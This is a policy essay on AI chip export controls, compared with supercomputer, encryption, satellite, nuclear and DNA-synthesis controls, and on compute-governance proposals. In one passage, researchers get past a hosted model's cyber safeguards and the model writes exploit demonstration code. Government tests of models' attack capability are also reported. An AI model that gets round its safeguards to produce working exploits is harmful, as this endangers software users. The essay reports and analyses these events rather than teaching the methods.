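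Critics add that scarcity changed Chinese developers' habits in ways that may outlast the controls. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train them, while efficient Chinese models spread abroad. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive went further in 2025, saying domestic chips had largely overcome the American restrictions, but the shortage a year later makes that hard to believe.

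There is better evidence that the controls made computing power scarcer in China than that they kept China from building strong models. The American Action Forum reaches a similar conclusion and compares the controls to CoCom, which delayed Soviet technological advances but did not prevent them.

The two cases imply different model lags over the next few years. If computing power is the main constraint, the lag should grow as the current gap in chip production carries over into China's total stock of chips. A 25-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and a hundredfold gap to about 17 months. If Chinese developers can keep making up for missing chips, the lag should stay near seven months.

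But a growing lag alone would not show that the chip controls caused it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, points out that Washington and American AI companies acted against smuggling, rentals and distillation in the same month. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, any of those three efforts could be responsible.

A clearer test would be a model that a Chinese developer trained from scratch on Chinese chips, without distilling an American model, and that outsiders tested with unpublished questions. If it came within six months or so of the best American model, the controls would have lost most of their power to slow Chinese AI development, though they could still limit how many people used the model. If developers with enough Chinese chips and money tried repeatedly and remained more than a year behind, the case for the controls would be much stronger.

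China had not clearly passed that test by late 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about half of Huawei's expected output of that chip for the year. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek will use them to run models and has no current plan to train on them. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, though a model's size does not establish its quality. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

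## Which lessons carry over to other dual-use technologies

Governments tried to withhold other dual-use technologies long before AI chips, and some officials want to do the same with newer ones. The table compares seven cases on features that affect whether withholding a technology is practical. The entries are judgements, and those for older cases describe the years when strict controls applied.

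| Technology | Physical or copyable | Suppliers | Visibility of use | Speed of change | Allied agreement | Civilian market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Physical | Very few | Low | Fast | Partial | Very large |
| Supercomputers (1990s) | Physical | Few, then many | Low | Fast | Partial | Small, then very large |
| Encryption | Copyable | Anyone with the code | Almost none | Moderate | Weak | Very large |
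| Commercial satellites | Physical | Few | High | Slow | Weak | Small |
| Nuclear supply | Physical | Few | High, with inspectors | Slow | Broad | Small |
| AI models | Copyable | Few at the top | High if hosted, none if published | Very fast | None | Very large |
| DNA synthesis | Physical machines, copyable sequences | Dozens | High when ordered, low on a private machine | Moderate | Partial | Medium |

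### Supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers using a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it sorted countries into four groups, with China and Russia in the third. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in that group without a licence, but the limit for military customers was 2,000 MTOPS.

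Washington kept raising these limits. In July 1999 it announced limits of 12,300 for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones, and in February 2000 it raised them to 20,000 and 12,500. That August it replaced both with a single limit of 28,000, which rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. Over six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, and the military limit rose 95-fold.

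Ordinary computers had caught up with the old limits. Apple joked about this in a 1999 television commercial that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer. Laboratories had also learned to link cheap PCs into clusters, which a limit on single machines did not cover.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who studied the policy at Stanford in 1995, argued that a sensible limit must be low enough to cover the computers that weapons designers need and high enough to exclude those too small, cheap and common to track. No useful limit exists if computers that cannot be tracked become powerful enough for weapons design.

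AI chips have not reached that point. Some gaming cards have approached or passed the main TPP threshold, but their small memory and slow links are a serious handicap for training a leading model. The fast processors of the 1990s were also sold openly in most of the world, whereas Huawei, the main alternative to American AI chips, can't yet meet demand in China. The supercomputer case is therefore a better guide to how a chip threshold becomes outdated than to whether chip controls can work.

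### Encryption

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the encryption controls of the 1990s as a failure. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but knowledge of it spread through academic publications and open-source software. The government, under pressure from industry, had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

For much of the decade, American companies could freely export software with keys of up to 40 bits, while customers at home could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A hundred computers each trying a million keys a second could try them all in about three hours. The same computers would need roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as long for a 128-bit key.

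Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and American code spread abroad despite export controls. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which the controls did not cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

I think "failure" is slightly too strong. Many everyday products had weak encryption or none until the late 1990s, so the controls probably helped American intelligence agencies for some years. But they also did lasting damage. In 2015, 15 years after the policy ended, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened "export" keys and that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

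### Commercial satellites

Satellites are physical, expensive and easy to watch once they are in orbit, and few companies make them. Export controls on them still went badly in one respect, because the United States restricted sales to friendly countries to stop leaks to China.

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from American companies helped investigate, and a congressional committee later concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving all commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999. An American supplier then needed State Department approval even for detailed technical discussions with a customer in France or Britain.

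European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and the French company Alcatel offered satellites that it said contained no parts covered by the American munitions rules. China could launch these satellites on its own rockets.

The American satellite industry blamed the export rules for a large loss of business. Estimates of the loss vary with the years chosen and with whether they count orders, exports or revenue. In one industry series, the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s. But the telecoms bust cut demand in the same years, and European firms were improving regardless of the rules. The market was also tiny. When customers order 20 large satellites a year, one contract moves market share by five percentage points.

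In 2013 Congress gave the president power to relax the rules, and in 2014 most communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, though the ban on sending them to China stayed. A narrower policy would have started with roughly these rules 15 years earlier.

Building an AI chip without American technology is much harder than building a satellite without American parts, because practically every advanced foundry uses American tools. But other countries have a similar incentive to try. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, China by building BeiDou, and Russia by restoring GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would have wanted their own military navigation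 systems anyway. Galileo is stronger evidence that American control leads other countries to build alternatives, because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies.

### Nuclear supply

Nuclear export controls have lasted longer than any of these, and they come with a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

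Export limits support the treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless it accepts inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure uranium enrichment, which helps them distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material typically contains around 90 per cent. AI chips have no comparable physical difference, because the same chip can run a shop's chatbot or a missile simulation.

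Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason there are fewer, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. The regime also failed to stop some technology from spreading. A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export condition although India had never joined the treaty, which weakened the promise that only countries that complied would benefit.

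### AI models

An AI model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it, as they can encryption software. But a developer that keeps the file on its own servers and sells only the model's answers can still refuse customers. The United States tried to control the file in 2025 and the answers in 2026.

#### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The control did not apply to models with published weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the May 2025 instruction not to enforce the rule also covered this control. The November 2026 rule formally deleted the control, according to Morrison Foerster.

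The control therefore left no record to judge it by, but its threshold would have become outdated, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the control would not have covered them. Developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the rule would mainly have affected where they could place copies abroad.

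#### The Mythos and Fable order

The 2026 control went much further. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was on general sale and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer of these safeguards and went only to selected security partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person.

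The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter rested on two powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these powers to restrict all foreigners worldwide. BIS had also long held that using software on a remote server is not an export, the same position that allowed Chinese companies to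 rent chips.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order did not deny China anything it could have gained from the reported technique. Anthropic had an interest in that finding. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior administration official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

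On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and computing power for government testing.

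So the order ended up pressuring a developer to change its safeguards, and it had little time to deny the technology to an adversary. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. No court ruled on the order either. A customer with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

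The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least publish the technical features that concern it, so that other developers can tell whether their models might raise the same concerns.

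#### What denying a model withholds

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denial cannot stop the spread of leading models and leads foreign customers to distrust American ones. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised access without borders. They call such releases a response to American policy, but only the timing and advertising could have been a response, because training a model takes longer than a day. Their claim about distrust is more plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

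The effect of denying access to the best closed models depends on how far they outperform the best model that anyone can download. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 with closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On 41 tasks that asked for working attacks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them.

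Denying access to the best models would therefore have withheld a real advantage that July, though this may not remain true for long. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so any export control has to work at another chokepoint. Chatham House, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), expects people to get around any single point of control and recommends several layers, including limits on access to running models.

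Unlike the seller of an exported chip, the developer of a hosted model can inspect each request and refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic could not reliably tell a Canadian from an American, but it could build a filter for requests to attack software. Although the filter blocks some harmless requests and misses some dangerous ones, it targets the danger directly and applies to American criminals too.

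### DNA synthesis

Biology offers a clearer test of whether to screen use or deny supply. Laboratories send a supplier the DNA sequence they want, and the supplier makes it chemically and ships it to them. The same service can supply a vaccine researcher or someone trying to rebuild a dangerous virus.

A DNA synthesis order contains much of the evidence about how the DNA will be used. A supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is before making anything. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agreed to do both. An AI chip carries no comparable evidence when it is sold, because the owner loads the software later. Even monitoring a running chip reveals little about its purpose. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated,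 and they could not identify the model's purpose.

Screening still has serious gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because if suppliers with 80 per cent of the market screen perfectly, a determined buyer will go to the rest, and the protection will be far less than 80 per cent.

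Denying DNA synthesis equipment looks worse. The basic chemistry dates from the early 1980s, many companies in many countries sell the machines, and second-hand ones are common. By 2021 the United States required export licences for automated machines that could make strands longer than 1,500 letters with few errors. But short strands can be joined, just as small computers can be linked, so a limit on strand length has the same weakness as a limit on single computers. In 2002 American researchers built a working poliovirus, with a genome of about 7,500 letters, from short strands they bought by mail. Denial by country also does nothing to stop a dangerous customer at home, and in biology one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

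Newer benchtop machines complicate screening by suppliers, because their owners can print DNA privately without ordering it from a supplier. Governments could require the machines to check each sequence before printing it, and support that screening by restricting the sale of machines that don't. For DNA, this seems better than withholding the equipment from whole countries, though it would work only if most countries that make the machines adopted it.

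### From denial to agreement

Some researchers want to build on the chip controls to create a system closer to the nuclear model. Ansari describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, who sees the American restrictions as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

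*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt training runs above an agreed size. Chips would have built-in limits on how much they can calculate, a global registry would record where they are and who uses them, and export controls and production caps would restrict supply. Barnett's plan is similar. States would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a threshold and let each other's inspectors check compliance. Companies could keep running existing models, provided nobody had yet trained a catastrophically dangerous one.

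Such an agreement would ban everyone, including American companies, from one dangerous activity, whereas the present controls bar one country from a wide range of activities. It might be useful to a government that mainly fears what the most powerful models could do, but it would be of little use to one that wants as large a lead as possible over China.

Much of the technology does not exist yet. One design that Ansari reviews would put up to 10,000 small security blocks on a chip to count its operations and stop it when its allowance runs out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the number in an H100, and would fit easily on the chip. But nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use.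 If work began in early 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035. By then China may have much more chipmaking capacity of its own, and an agreement would have to cover those factories too. Ansari thinks the chips need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with them, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies.

#### Why would China agree?

The political objection is harder to answer than the technical one. The United States designed the chip controls to hold China back, so China has little reason to accept the same mechanisms under an international name. Inspectors would want to visit Huawei's data centres and SMIC's factories, and China could see a location check as the first step towards a remote off switch.

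Denying a country chips also makes later verification harder, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them and no registry will list them. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 could in principle support about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. They are scattered among many owners, which makes them less useful for training but also harder to find.

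Supporters can answer that the nuclear regime was also unequal, since it let five countries keep their weapons, yet most of the world joined. China attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for two decades before joining in 1992. But it had tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. That precedent suggests that China might accept limits on AI computing once it is strong enough to be treated as an equal, an outcome the chip controls are meant to delay.

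The supporters' better argument is that a refusal need not be final. Barnett classes refusal as reversible, unlike the spread of better algorithms, which is almost impossible to undo. A frightening AI accident could change minds in Beijing and Washington, and governments would then be glad to have tracking methods ready. Tech Policy Press describes a planned AI dialogue between the two governments as a way to begin sooner.

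Under nuclear export rules, a non-nuclear state that wants a foreign reactor knows it must open its facilities to inspectors. The chip rules have no equivalent, because nothing a Chinese company or the Chinese government could agree to would remove China from the group of restricted countries. Washington could change that by promising a defined supply of chips in return for inspections, but in 2026 China left licensed H200s sitting in Hong Kong, so the promise of chips alone may no longer have much influence. Beijing might care more about whether American developers accepted the same limits. That would mean allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres, possibly including military ones, and none of these proposals can work without those inspectors.
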